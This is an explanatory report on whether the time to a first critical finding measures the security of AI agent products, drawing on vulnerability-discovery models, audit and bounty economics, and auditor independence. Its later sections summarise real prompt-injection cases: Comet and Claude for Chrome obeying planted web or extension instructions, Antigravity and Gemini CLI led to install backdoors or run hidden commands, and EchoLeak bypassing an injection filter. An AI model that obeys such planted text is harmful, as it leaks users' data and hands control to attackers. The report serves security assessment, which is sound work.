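Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, applied the result in 2002 to the dispute over whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more. Suppose testers would find one bug in about ten minutes and another in about 42, and hiding the code makes every bug seven times harder to find. The first now takes over an hour and the second nearly five hours. But if all the earlier testers also worked without the code, they removed fewer bugs, and more of the easy ones are left. The two effects cancel out:

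(1/7) × k/(t/7) = k/t

The wait for an auditor's first finding therefore depends on how the auditor's access compares with earlier testers' access. If the assistant's maker had tested it only through the chat window, and access to the code made flaws seven times easier to find, an auditor with the code would find the first flaw about seven times sooner than an auditor testing the same product without it. Anderson's later version of the argument, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, presents the equivalence as a baseline, because most real systems depart from the model's assumptions in important ways.

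Anderson also describes an extreme version of the product with fifty hard flaws. A system has a million bugs, each taking a billion hours to find. An attacker looking for any of them needs about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the one the attacker finds is about 0.1 percent, so the next attacker still needs about 1,000 hours. In this case, a long time to the first finding would be accurate evidence of resistance, but the maker could barely improve that resistance by fixing bugs one at a time.

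### Discovery measured in months

Researchers who use public records of flaws seldom know how much effort went into finding the flaws. They usually count months since release instead, and fit a curve, called a vulnerability discovery model, to the total number of flaws found so far.

Alhazmi and Malaiya, in *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, compared five of these models in 2005. In their own, the rate of discovery is

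dΩ/dt = AΩ(B − Ω)

where Ω is the number of flaws found so far, B is the number that people will eventually find, and A is a constant. The rate rises at first because a new operating system attracts more users and more attention. It peaks when half the flaws have come to light, then falls as fewer remain and people move to a newer system. The result is an S-shaped logistic curve.

The models were fitted to the records of Windows 95, Windows XP and Red Hat Linux 6.2, which had between 50 and 118 known flaws each. Only the logistic model fitted all three, and the *k*/*t* model fitted none.

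This isn't strong evidence against *k*/*t*, because Anderson's *t* measures testing, while Alhazmi and Malaiya's measures months. They acknowledge that the other models assume steady testing, although people put more effort into systems that are popular at the time. They had also developed a model based on effort, which they estimated from the number of computers running the system. It fitted very well, but the data for it can be very hard to collect.

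The logistic equation can't describe a first finding, because the discovery rate is zero as long as Ω, the number of flaws found so far, is zero. The curve for Windows 95 avoids this by starting with about 0.7 of a flaw already found. Its initial rate is about one-eighteenth of its peak rate, even though no one had yet removed any flaws. A long wait in calendar time may therefore mean only that few people had started looking.

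In *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Nguyen and Massacci (2013) carried out what they describe as the first systematic test by researchers who hadn't proposed any of the models. They assembled 96 data sets from several sources, covering 30 releases of Internet Explorer, Firefox, Chrome and Safari. For each release, they fitted eight models to the data available in a given month, then checked the predictions against later data. Earlier studies had mostly fitted a curve to the whole record at once, which shows how well a model describes past data but not how well it predicts new data.

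They rejected outright both *k*/*t*, with *t* again measured in months, and the model that had fitted Windows XP best in 2005. A straight line worked best in a browser's first year, and the logistic model worked best in the second and third years. None of the models could predict 24 months ahead. The published version, *An empirical methodology to evaluate vulnerability discovery models* (2014), also favours the straight line for the first 6 to 12 months.

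A straight line means that people find flaws at a constant rate. This would happen for a while in the product with fifty hard flaws, but it could also happen if people search for more hours each month while finding fewer flaws per hour. The monthly totals don't show which explanation is correct.

### The cost of the next flaw

Automated searches give a clearer picture, because a computer can count every attempt. In fuzzing, one program feeds another huge numbers of random or altered inputs until something goes wrong. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Their model is the rate model again, with attempts in place of hours. If a random input triggers flaw *i* with probability pᵢ, the expected number of flaws found after *n* inputs is

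S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines would take less than a minute to find the flaws that one machine found in five hours and forty minutes. But finding each additional flaw within the same period required multiplying the number of machines, so the computing needed grew exponentially. They rescaled the times recorded on one machine, which assumes that many machines can share the work without any loss, so the computing needed in practice would be higher.

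Their curve for new flaws has the same shape as *k*/*t*. If findings arrive at a rate of *k*/*t*, their total grows as *k* times the logarithm of *t*, so each new flaw multiplies the total effort by a constant factor. This pattern failed when researchers measured time in months, but it fits much better when they measure effort.

One part of the experiment comes close to measuring a time to first finding. The fuzzer ran on 25 programs, each with at least one known flaw, and stopped at the first crash. It found the flaw in one program within twenty seconds in all twenty runs, but never found the flaw in two others in six hours. These times differ by a factor of more than a thousand and mostly reflect how easy one particular flaw in each program was to reach.

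The 36 person-hours offer the retailer little protection against an attacker with far more computing power, at least for the part of the search that machines can run in parallel. But doubling the audit from ten days to twenty might add only one or two critical findings, or none. Skilled testers can do better because they choose their attacks instead of generating them at random, though Brady and colleagues' debugging teams also soon ran into diminishing returns.

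### Gaps between successive findings

An auditor who keeps working after the first critical finding can learn much more. To see how, add a third imaginary product to the first two. It has ten flaws, the easiest with a rate of 0.25 per hour and each of the others half as easy to find as the one before. All three products start with a discovery rate of about 0.5, so the first finding takes about two hours on average in each. If the auditor counts every flaw once, the expected totals are:

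| Auditor-hours | One easy flaw | Ten flaws, each harder than the last | Fifty hard flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 5.9 | 31.6 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 47.5 |

The products are almost impossible to tell apart after two hours, but easy to distinguish by thirty. In the product with fifty flaws, the gaps between findings stay close to two hours for a long time, while in the product with ten, the total hours worked roughly double with each new finding.

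Even the gap between the first and second findings helps distinguish the two products. Suppose the first finding came at two hours and the maker has fixed the flaw. A second critical finding would rule out the product with one flaw. If six more hours pass without a second finding, the evidence favours that product over the one with fifty flaws by about 19 to 1. The time to the first finding couldn't favour either product, however many auditors measured it. The later gaps are also more relevant to the retailer, who will use the assistant after the fix.

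Gaps between discoveries can mislead a reader who doesn't know what the auditors were doing. Meyers and colleagues could reconstruct the timing of 45 discoveries in the student contest. The teams made 21 of them in the first three hours, 22 in the next three and only two in the last seven. Under *k*/*t*, they should have made about as many in the last seven hours as in the second three. The teams may have turned to exploiting and documenting what they had already found, or the records may be incomplete, since 53 other discoveries lacked enough evidence for a full timeline. A reader who saw only the counts might conclude that the network had almost run out of flaws.

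Counting time when the teams couldn't work can also distort the gaps. In the same study, discovery took an average of 517 minutes for flaws such as default passwords and leaked information, and 596 minutes for flaws in access control. Since 43 of the 45 discoveries came within the first six hours of work, these averages must include the 11 hours overnight when the teams had no access to the network. A flaw found on the second morning therefore appears much harder to find than one found the evening before, even if the team needed only a few more minutes of work.

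Another problem is deciding what counts as a separate finding. Nguyen and Massacci describe a security problem in Firefox 13 that appears as one entry in Mozilla's advisories, three in its bug tracker and three in the US national database. Depending on the source, this is either a single finding or three findings with no time between them. The choice of source changes the estimated discovery rate but not the time to the first finding.

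Some findings also depend on earlier ones. All ten student teams discovered that a database still had its default password, and eight of them went on to run their own code through that database. One team logged in 133 minutes after the contest began and was running its code about five minutes later. The second step was quick because the first had given the team access, so the short gap isn't evidence of a very high discovery rate. Fixing the password would have blocked that route, so an auditor estimating how many independent flaws remain should treat such a chain as one finding.

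The learning phase from the Swedish experiments also affects the gaps between findings. If the second finding takes less time than the first, the auditor may simply have become better at testing this product. Learning affects the third and later gaps less, but few audits produce enough critical findings to measure them.

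## How do audit fees and bounties affect when the first finding arrives?

How testers are paid can change the time to the first critical finding even when the product stays the same. A company that buys a penetration test usually pays for an agreed number of person-days, including time spent learning the product, and receives a report at the end. A bounty pays only for reported flaws, so time spent learning the product goes unpaid unless it leads to one.

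### What the buyer pays for

The buyer and the testing firm agree on terms before anyone attacks the product. ADVISORI, a German consultancy, begins with a preparation phase that defines the scope, objectives and methodology. The budget limits how long the search can last. At the invented audit's rate of $250 an hour, $8,000 would have bought 32 person-hours, and the testers would have stopped four hours short of confirming the email flaw.

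Testers spend some of the hours on setup. If the three testers spent all of Monday getting accounts and building a test shop, the search took only about 15 of the 36 person-hours. A maker that prepares the accounts in advance would get an earlier first finding even though its product is no weaker. Access to source code can speed up the search, but testers who first spent 40 hours reading the code would report a later finding than testers who needed only 36 hours without it.

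The order of work can matter even more. Suppose the testers divide their 210 person-hours equally among five parts of the assistant, and the email flaw takes 10 person-hours to find once they start on incoming mail. They find the flaw after 10 person-hours if they test incoming mail first and after 178 if they test it last. Buyers with small budgets often steer testers towards the parts most likely to have flaws. msg's *penetration tests 3 arguments for the boss* suggests concentrating on areas known to be at high risk, so that the test doesn't use up the year's security budget. The first finding should then arrive sooner, unless the flaw is in a part that the buyer left out.

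A critical finding may also end the search. The testers might spend their remaining days demonstrating the damage the flaw can do, or the buyer might stop the testing until the maker has fixed it. This doesn't change the time to the first finding, but the buyer loses the times between later findings, which are more informative.

The maker may also press testers to lower the severity rating. Persuading them to change a 9.0 to an 8.9 changes the result from 36 person-hours to "more than 210". Testers on a fixed fee gain little by refusing a client who may hire them again. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information about AI assessments rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. They would let a company correct factual errors in a report but not unduly influence its conclusions.

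Some testing firms work out a price per finding from their own records. SensePost's *Incorporating cost into appsec metrics for organisations* (2011) proposes dividing the number of findings by the days of testing. For a client with 0.7 high or critical findings per day, testers find one every 1.4 days on average. This average covers many projects and includes the gaps after each first finding, so it doesn't measure the time to a first critical finding. SensePost also notes that days of testing aren't independent, since an analyst on a four-week project sees only a small part of the client's software.

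Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for an AAL-1 audit starts at $300,000. At $250 an hour, that would pay for 1,200 person-hours, nearly six times as many as the retailer's audit. They give equally rough estimates of around $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Much of that money would go on interviews, documents and monitoring, so an audit at three times the price wouldn't necessarily include three times as much searching for flaws.

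### When is a test worth buying?

*Optimal Information Security Investment with Penetration Testing* (Böhme and Félegyházi, 2010) models a company that doesn't know which of its weak points is cheapest to attack. In each round, an attacker uses the cheapest unprotected one if the attack costs no more than the loot is worth. The company then protects that point, which costs 1 unit in every later round. The company can also buy a penetration test beforehand. A successful test identifies the weak point the attacker would have used, and the company protects it before the attack.

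Suppose ten weak points are left, each attack costs the company 25 units, and every test succeeds. Without tests, the company suffers ten attacks. If it buys a test in every round, the tests find five of the weak points and attacks reveal the other five, so it saves 125 units. But it also pays for protection sooner, which costs an extra 30 units in total. The five tests are worth buying if each costs less than (125 − 30)/5 = 19 units.

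The model's main result is that once a company starts testing, it should continue until it has no weak points worth attacking. Later tests are worth more because they add fewer rounds of extra protection. At a price of half a unit per test, the first test in the example gains the company 14.5 units and the fifth gains it 22.5. An early critical finding is therefore a reason to buy more testing. But decision makers often stop after an initial round because finding some problems gives them a false sense of security, according to work by Arkin, Stender and McGraw cited by Böhme and Félegyházi.

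In Böhme and Félegyházi's numerical examples, testing prevented up to about 50 cents of additional losses per dollar of security spending. The gain could turn negative when a test cost ten times as much as one round of protection. These results depend on weak points staying the same and on protection always working. An agent that changes every week could go from ten weak points to twelve while the company is still paying to find the first five. Böhme and Félegyházi left comparing their results with industry data to future work.

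### Measuring security by price

A bounty might measure a system's security as well as reveal its flaws. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He argued that makers neglected security because customers couldn't compare the security of different products, and that a price would let customers do so.

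If someone sells a working attack for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so the cost of breaking the product is at most $5,000. The maker can establish a minimum by offering everyone a reward for each new flaw and fixing every reported flaw until the reports stop. Anyone able to find another flaw for less than the reward would presumably have claimed the reward. A rival can establish the maximum without the maker's consent by buying a flaw in the product.

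Schechter suggests that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. He adds that the protection fails if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. An attack on the email assistant would probably work against every shop that uses it, so the maker would have to compare the cost to break with what an attacker could gain from all those shops combined.

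A high fixed reward overpays for easy flaws, so Schechter proposed starting low and raising the reward over time. A tester who has found a flaw can wait for a higher reward, but another tester may claim it first. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) recognised this as an auction with one buyer and many sellers, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it. In his example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by $1 an hour (he writes "$1/day", but his totals match only an hourly increase). After two weeks without a report, it reaches $436.

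The reward then depends only on the time since the last report. A reward of $436 means that fourteen days have passed without a report, regardless of how many people were looking. Ozment would keep the number of testers secret to make it harder for them to agree to hold out for more money, but a buyer would need that number to interpret the wait. The first report may also come well after the first discovery, because a tester who finds a flaw on the first day and wants $400 has to wait twelve and a half days.

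Ozment suggests a high opening reward to attract testers early, since learning a product takes a lot of work but testers only have to do it once. A maker who follows this advice would get an earlier first report, which might make the product look less secure.

### When nobody claims the reward

Ozment treats the size of an unclaimed reward as an approximate minimum for the cost to break a product. He considers this estimate most useful for comparing products. It works only if people who could find a flaw know about the reward, think it worth the effort, and have no better offer.

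Suppose a researcher values her time at $100 an hour and needs 40 hours to learn the email assistant and 36 to find the flaw. The work costs her $7,600. If she thinks she has only a one in four chance of finding something, reporting it first and getting the full reward, she won't start for less than $30,400. A reward of $20,000 could therefore go unclaimed even though she could find the flaw for $7,600. A reward of $500 would almost certainly go unclaimed, but that would show only that the flaw costs more than $500 to find, which is weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

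The absence of findings is even less informative if few people have heard of the offer, as was the case during the 190 days when the assistant's own bounty drew none. Ozment proposes that testers register with an independent third party in exchange for lower fees, which would at least give the maker a rough count of testers.

Other buyers may pay more. Redmondmag's *Researchers Seek Cash for Software Flaws* (2007) describes one researcher who received hundreds of dollars for each of about a dozen submissions to iDefense, which bought information about flaws. Another, named Miller, priced a flaw at $50,000 in a sale to the government. A maker offering a few hundred dollars could learn very little if someone in Miller's position reported nothing. However, a higher price elsewhere only helps researchers who can find the buyer. Miller had trouble identifying buyers, and in one case the vendor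 fixed the problem before he could complete the sale.

In July 2007, a Swiss company opened an auction site for unpatched flaws to make selling them easier. *Bug Brokers* (Vaas, 2007) reports that researchers and brokers liked the idea of a fair market price but complained that they didn't know who ran the site. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes a study of the market for such flaws, concludes that price alone doesn't control the market. It also finds that bounties speed up discovery most in less mature software. HackerOne runs bounty programmes for other companies, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

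Ozment describes how a tester can claim the reward for a flaw and also sell it to criminals, who can use it for the days or weeks before the maker fixes it. He proposes withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the fix, which deters resale only if the criminals offer less than the withheld amount.

### How bounty programmes change with age

Most real bounties have been simpler than these auctions. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of rewards for flaws in two browsers:

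| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | about $580,000 | about $570,000 |
| Bounties | 501 | 190 |
| Average per bounty | about $1,160 | $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories | 28% | 24% |

Chrome's bounty programme usually paid little but sometimes a lot, while Firefox's paid fixed amounts. Chrome paid less than half as much per flaw on average and received more than twice as many, so a higher average bounty doesn't guarantee more reports. The browsers also differed in architecture, to which Finifter and colleagues attribute Firefox's much larger number of critical flaws. About three-quarters of the patched flaws in both browsers came from outside the programmes, so the first bounty report may come long after the first finding.

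SecurityWeek reported that bug bounty programmes could be from two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring expert researchers. This is partly because the programmes don't pay for failed searches. Finifter and colleagues found that participants typically earned less than they would in a full-time job, and that most recipients had received only one reward. A programme can therefore be cheap for its owner even when its first finding takes a lot of other people's time.

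*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Reports typically surged within weeks of a programme's launch, and this surge produced most of the discoveries. The rate then fell roughly as 1/t^0.4. After 16 weeks, it would be about a third of the rate after one week, whereas under Brady and colleagues' *k*/*t* it would be a sixteenth. Maillart and colleagues suggest that the slower decline may come from how people schedule their work and attract others to a programme. Twitter's reports, however, arrived at an almost constant rate, and those of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

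These curves can't show how long the first finding took, because Maillart and colleagues date each programme's start from its first paid bounty. Researchers have reason to move to newer programmes, since their chance of finding another flaw in the same one falls faster than the accumulated rewards rise. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Reports on an agent might therefore drop off because another company has just opened a bounty.

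Changes in a bounty programme's rules also affect when the first finding arrives. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced that reports would need a simple, reproducible test case to be eligible for a reward. Researchers now have to do more work before they can claim a reward, so the first eligible report may arrive later. It will also be more like an auditor's confirmed finding.

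### Two equal products with different rewards

Google raised its bounties in July 2024, after more than a decade without substantial changes. The maximum for flaws in its most important services went from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that reports of flaws in this top tier rose from 0.33 to 3.33 a month. Researchers already in the program shifted their effort towards these flaws, and a few very productive newcomers joined them.

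Suppose two companies sell identical copies of an agent, and one offers Google's old rewards while the other offers the new ones. If reports arrive at the rates Google saw, and at a constant rate for each company, the results are:

| | Old rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-tier reports per month | 0.33 | 3.33 |
| Average wait for the first report | 3 months | 9 days |
| Chance of no report in the first month | 72% | 4% |
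| Average payment per flaw | about $7,400 | about $16,600 |

The copy with the higher reward has ten times the discovery rate, so it would get its first report sooner about 91 percent of the time. The discovery rates of the "weak" and "strong" products compared earlier also differ by a factor of ten. A buyer who knew only the dates would probably choose the copy with the lower reward, although both copies have the same flaws.

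By Schechter's reasoning, a sale price is only an upper limit on what a flaw cost to find. The first flaw in the copy with the old rewards sells for about $7,400, less than half the price of the same flaw in the other copy, but both sales are consistent with a cost of $5,000. A buyer who treated the prices as costs might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the copy with the old rewards is cheaper to break.

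The size of the effect is uncertain. The monthly rates correspond to only six reports in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after. At the low end of Wang and colleagues' 95 percent interval for the response to pay, the first report would take about 24 days instead of nine. Google also launched a separate programme for its cloud services in October 2024, which may have brought in some of the reports. The tier also describes where a flaw is, not how severe it is. The number of reports rated high or critical rose much less, by about 2.6 percent for each 10 percent increase in pay, compared with 72 percent for the top tier. A company that doubled its rewards might therefore see only a modest change in the time to its first critical finding.

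Ozment imagines a company that pays bounties for four flaws and fixes them. A rival that has never offered a bounty then advertises that nobody has found a flaw in its own product.

### Who pays the auditor?

Suppose the email assistant's maker chooses the auditors and pays their $52,500 fee. The auditors would like to be hired again, and the maker would like the first critical finding to come late or not at all. The maker can report a later finding without asking anyone to lie. If the time to first critical finding is exponentially distributed with a mean of 36 person-hours, a maker that commissions three separate audits and shows customers only the slowest will report about 66 person-hours on average.

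Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also call for disclosure of financial ties and for waiting periods when people move between auditing and the industry. Their requirements are stricter at higher assurance levels. AAL-1 requires little more than the usual disclosure of conflicts, AAL-2 adds limits on how much an auditor depends on particular clients for revenue, and AAL-3 requires funding from someone other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

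In Ozment's design, the maker hands over the reward money in advance, and a third party checks each report, rates its severity and pays the tester. The maker therefore can't save money by calling a critical flaw minor. But the third party knows less about the product than the maker does, so Ozment requires every report to include a program that demonstrates the flaw.

The payer could also be a competitor, as in Schechter's plan, but a competitor has as much reason to want an early finding as the maker has to want a late one. Schechter would have a trusted party confirm that the flaw works and that the competitor paid the stated price. The retailer has a better reason to want an accurate answer, since it could lose customers' data by trusting a weak product or miss out on a useful assistant by rejecting a sound one. But if every retailer had to buy its own $52,500 audit, most would probably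 rely on the maker's audit instead.

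## How quickly have serious flaws been found in AI agent products?

In 2025 and 2026, security companies reported serious flaws in Google's Antigravity one day after launch, in Google's Gemini CLI after two days and in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome after eight. Two automated testers each broke into a product in under two hours. But testers who find nothing rarely publish that result, so these times come almost entirely from successful attacks.

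### An audit before launch

Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant, before releasing it. The assistant can read pages, search the browsing history and operate websites where the user is already logged in. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the audit, which took place in April 2025.

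The auditors worked from a threat model, a map of where attackers could get in and what they could reach. They divided the product into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools could carry data between them. They developed four prompt injection techniques and used them to build five demonstrations. In each one, a user asked for a summary of a web page and the attacker received the user's Gmail messages.

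An auditor could count these as five findings, four, or only one, since they all relied on the assistant trusting text from web pages too much.

Trail of Bits doesn't give the number of person-days or the time of the first success, so the audit can't be timed on any of the five clocks. The account does show how much luck can affect the time to a first success. One attack worked with the auditors' first draft of the text but failed after they made a trivial correction. If they had started with the corrected version, they might have recorded a failure and spent hours on something else.

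Perplexity's security lead said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Comet came out in July 2025, according to Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue*. On 25 July, Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that a comment on a social media page could make Comet's assistant hand over what an attacker needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that this attack also began with a request for a summary and involved the user's Gmail.

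Brave found its flaw in Comet at most 24 days after launch, but Trail of Bits had found the same kind of weakness about three months earlier, in an April audit. Counting from launch leaves out that earlier finding. By Brady and colleagues' reasoning, the audit should have made the next flaw harder to find. Perhaps it did, and without the audit someone might have taken over an account on Comet's first day.

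### A test the day after launch

Antigravity is a programming tool whose AI agents write, run and check code. Google released it on 18 November 2025, and the security company Mindgard found a flaw the next day, according to its report *Forced Descent* (2025). An attacker could prepare a folder of code that got the agent to install a backdoor on the computer of anyone who worked on that code. The backdoor ran the attacker's commands whenever Antigravity started, even after the user removed and reinstalled the program. Antigravity's strictest settings didn't prevent the attack.

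Mindgard itself chose to test Google's Antigravity and says it found the flaw within 24 hours of launch. It is unclear how much work that took, since it could have been one person working for three hours or six people working all day. The team also had a head start, because Google had built Antigravity on Visual Studio Code, a widely used editor, and Mindgard had already published research on the hidden instructions inside other AI products.

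Google closed the report after two days, saying it already knew about the issue. Mindgard objected, and Google reopened the report the same day. On 25 November, Google passed it to the product team but said the flaw didn't seem severe enough for a reward, pending a closer look by its rewards panel. The first serious finding took one day by Mindgard's account, but the flaw would not count as a critical finding under Google's initial assessment.

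While Mindgard waited for an answer, two other researchers published flaws in Antigravity. One of them, Johann Rehberger, described five, none of which matched Mindgard's. In April, The Hacker News (2026) reported another flaw, which Pillar Security had found and Google had since patched. It bypassed a mode that Google had designed to restrict what the agent could do.

The lack of overlap is probably better evidence about Antigravity than the one-day figure. It suggests that Antigravity is more like the imaginary product with fifty hard flaws than the one with a single easy flaw. But some overlap may go unseen, because Google accepts only the first report of a flaw for its bounty, so later finders have less reason to publish.

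### Ten findings and their dates

Gemini CLI lets programmers use Google's Gemini model from the command line. Google released it on 25 June 2025, and two days later the security company Tracebit reported that the tool could run an attacker's commands without the user noticing. The user only had to ask about a folder of code that the attacker had prepared and approve one harmless-looking command. Several other people independently found at least part of this flaw within a month.

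Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's Claude operate the user's browser. Its beta version came out on 18 December 2025, according to Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude Chrome Extension*. Three companies have since reported ways to give the assistant unauthorised instructions:

- Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes a flaw that let any website do so, which the company reported on 26 December.
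- LayerX found that any other extension in the same browser could do so. LatestLY dates that report to 27 April 2026.
- Manifold Security found that other extensions could still start certain built-in tasks in version 1.0.80, which Anthropic released on 7 July, according to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*.

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's machine and takes requests through messaging apps. It launched publicly in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) describes how the security company Ethiack set up its own copy and started an automated tester at 13:21 UTC on 26 January 2026. By 15:05, the tester had confirmed that a single visit to a malicious website could give an attacker control.

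An AI agent broke into the last product, McKinsey's Lilli platform, within two hours. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023 and had been running it for more than two years when the agent broke in.

| Product | Tester | Time since launch | Time since testing began | What the flaw allowed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Trail of Bits | About 3 months before launch | Not published | Reading the user's email | Before launch, according to Perplexity |
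| Antigravity | Mindgard | 1 day | Not published | A lasting backdoor | None by 25 November 2025 |
| Gemini CLI | Tracebit | 2 days | Not published | Running hidden commands | 28 days after the report |
| Claude for Chrome | Koi | 8 days | Not published | Instructions from any website | 20 days after the report |
| Comet | Brave | At most 24 days | Not published | Taking over an account | Two fixes, both incomplete |
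| OpenClaw | Ethiack | 2 to 3 months | 1 hour 44 minutes | Control of the user's computer | 2 days after the report |
| Comet | Brave | 2 to 3 months | Not published | Instructions hidden in images | No date published |
| Claude for Chrome | LayerX | 130 days | Not published | Instructions from any extension | Partial, after 9 days |
| Claude for Chrome | Manifold Security | About 7 months at most | Not published | Starting built-in tasks | None in version 1.0.80 |
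| Lilli | CodeWall | More than 2 years | Under 2 hours | Reading and changing the whole database | 1 day after the report |

The third Comet entry comes from PPC Land, which reports that Brave found the image flaw on 1 October 2025. Only two of the ten findings include the time from the start of testing to discovery. In both cases, the tester was an AI system whose maker sells automated testing and so has an obvious reason to publish a short time.

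Lilli has the largest gap between measures, with a time from launch more than 8,000 times as long as its testing time. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that the model use cost $20, and CodeWall says the agent needed fifteen attempts in the last stage before data came out. No person took part in the attack, so the person-hours were close to zero, excluding the work of building the agent. The two-hour testing time is an upper limit because it runs until the agent had full control of the database, and the agent must have confirmed its first flaw before then.

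*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform. Here’s what holds up* (Kiledjian, 2026) considers the vulnerability credible but says the evidence doesn't fully support the claimed scope of the damage. This casts more doubt on how severe the flaw was than on how quickly it was found.

Even a well-logged finding can be given several dates. Ethiack confirmed the OpenClaw flaw on 26 January and published it on the 29th. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), which describes an independent discovery of the same flaw, appeared on 1 February, and MITRE (2026), a research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI, uses that date. The University of Toronto dates the first public disclosure to 3 February. The reported repair time varies too. Admin By Request, a software vendor, says the patch came within 24 hours of the initial report, but in Branquinho's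 log the fix came about 51 hours after Ethiack's report. Admin By Request may have been counting from depthfirst's report.

Most of the times measured from launch are also upper limits. Anthropic told LayerX that it already knew about the flaw, and Google told Mindgard much the same. If both companies were right, someone had found those flaws earlier, perhaps before launch.

### How many of these findings were critical?

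None of the ten clearly counts as a critical finding, though Gemini CLI's flaw comes close. Google first rated it S4, the lowest class on a scale that runs up to S0, then raised it to S1, one class below the top, on 23 July. If an auditor counted S1 as critical, the time to first critical finding would be two days, or 28 days if the clock ran until Google assigned that rating.

OpenClaw's flaw has the best-documented discovery time, but it isn't critical on the standard CVSS scale. runZero's *Latest OpenClaw vulnerability* gives its score as 8.8, which is high, although depthfirst calls the flaw critical. By CVSS, Ethiack's tester had not made a critical finding after 1 hour and 44 minutes. OpenClaw may well have had critical flaws, since Admin By Request mentions a broader audit that listed 512 flaws in it, eight of them critical.

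A flaw's severity rating can also depend on the user's settings. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that Manifold Security rates its Claude for Chrome finding as high by default, but as critical if the user has let the assistant act without asking. The Hacker News (2026) explains that with the default setting, the user still has to click an approval box before the forged task runs. Two auditors could find this flaw at the same time, but only the one who had changed that setting would record it as a critical finding.

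### Ordinary flaws and prompt injection

CodeWall got into Lilli through a mistake in how the software passed text to its database. Programmers have known about this kind of mistake for decades, and it would have been just as dangerous if Lilli had no language model. The OpenClaw flaw was also an ordinary mistake in the software that connects the assistant to the user's browser. Makers can usually repair such flaws completely once they know about them. McKinsey closed the openings the day after CodeWall's email.

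The time taken to find a flaw of this kind fits the rate model well, because repairing the flaw removes its whole contribution to the discovery rate. But the time is little help in judging how well the model resists planted instructions, so a buyer would be mistaken to treat Lilli's two hours as evidence about prompt injection.

Prompt injection has no complete fix, because a language model receives its user's instructions and an attacker's text in the same form and can't reliably tell them apart. A maker can block one attack and still leave countless variations of it. Perplexity first patched the flaw Brave had found in Comet on 27 July 2025, and Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. The attack appeared to be fixed on 13 August, but Brave learned after publishing its account on 20 August that it still worked. Each patch lowers the discovery rate a little, as repairing one of fifty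 hard flaws does. The time from a fix to the next finding is then more informative than the time to the first finding, and for Comet it was about a day.

Testers also bring attacks from one product to the next, which shortens their learning phase. In January 2025, the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email extract company data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any click by the user. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The attack resembles the email flaw in the invented audit. It needed several bypasses chained together, one of which evaded Microsoft's own filter for prompt injection, according to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*. But Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, calls it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects the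 same problem in any system that has private data, reads text from attackers and can send data out.

If he is right, a quick finding may be stronger evidence about this type of product than about the one tested. Sahib, who co-wrote Brave's report, takes a similar view in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, arguing that Brave's repeated findings showed a risk across the industry, not one company's bad practice. Aikido, a security vendor, advises buyers to assume that any agent reading untrusted content is vulnerable. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that attacks on many major models in 2025 succeeded within relatively few attempts, although the success rate was falling.

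Tracebit's results count against the strongest version of this view. Tracebit also investigated OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable to the attack that worked on Gemini CLI. Their models seemed to resist planted instructions better, and the software around the models checked commands more carefully. So products of the same type differed, at least against this one attack.

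The surrounding software also determines how much damage a successful injection does. After Google's fix, the planted text in Tracebit's test no longer ran anything secretly, because Gemini CLI showed the user the malicious command and asked for approval. Google had changed how the program handles commands, but the model may have been as easy to mislead as before. A maker can therefore lengthen the time to a first *critical* finding without lengthening the time to a first successful injection.

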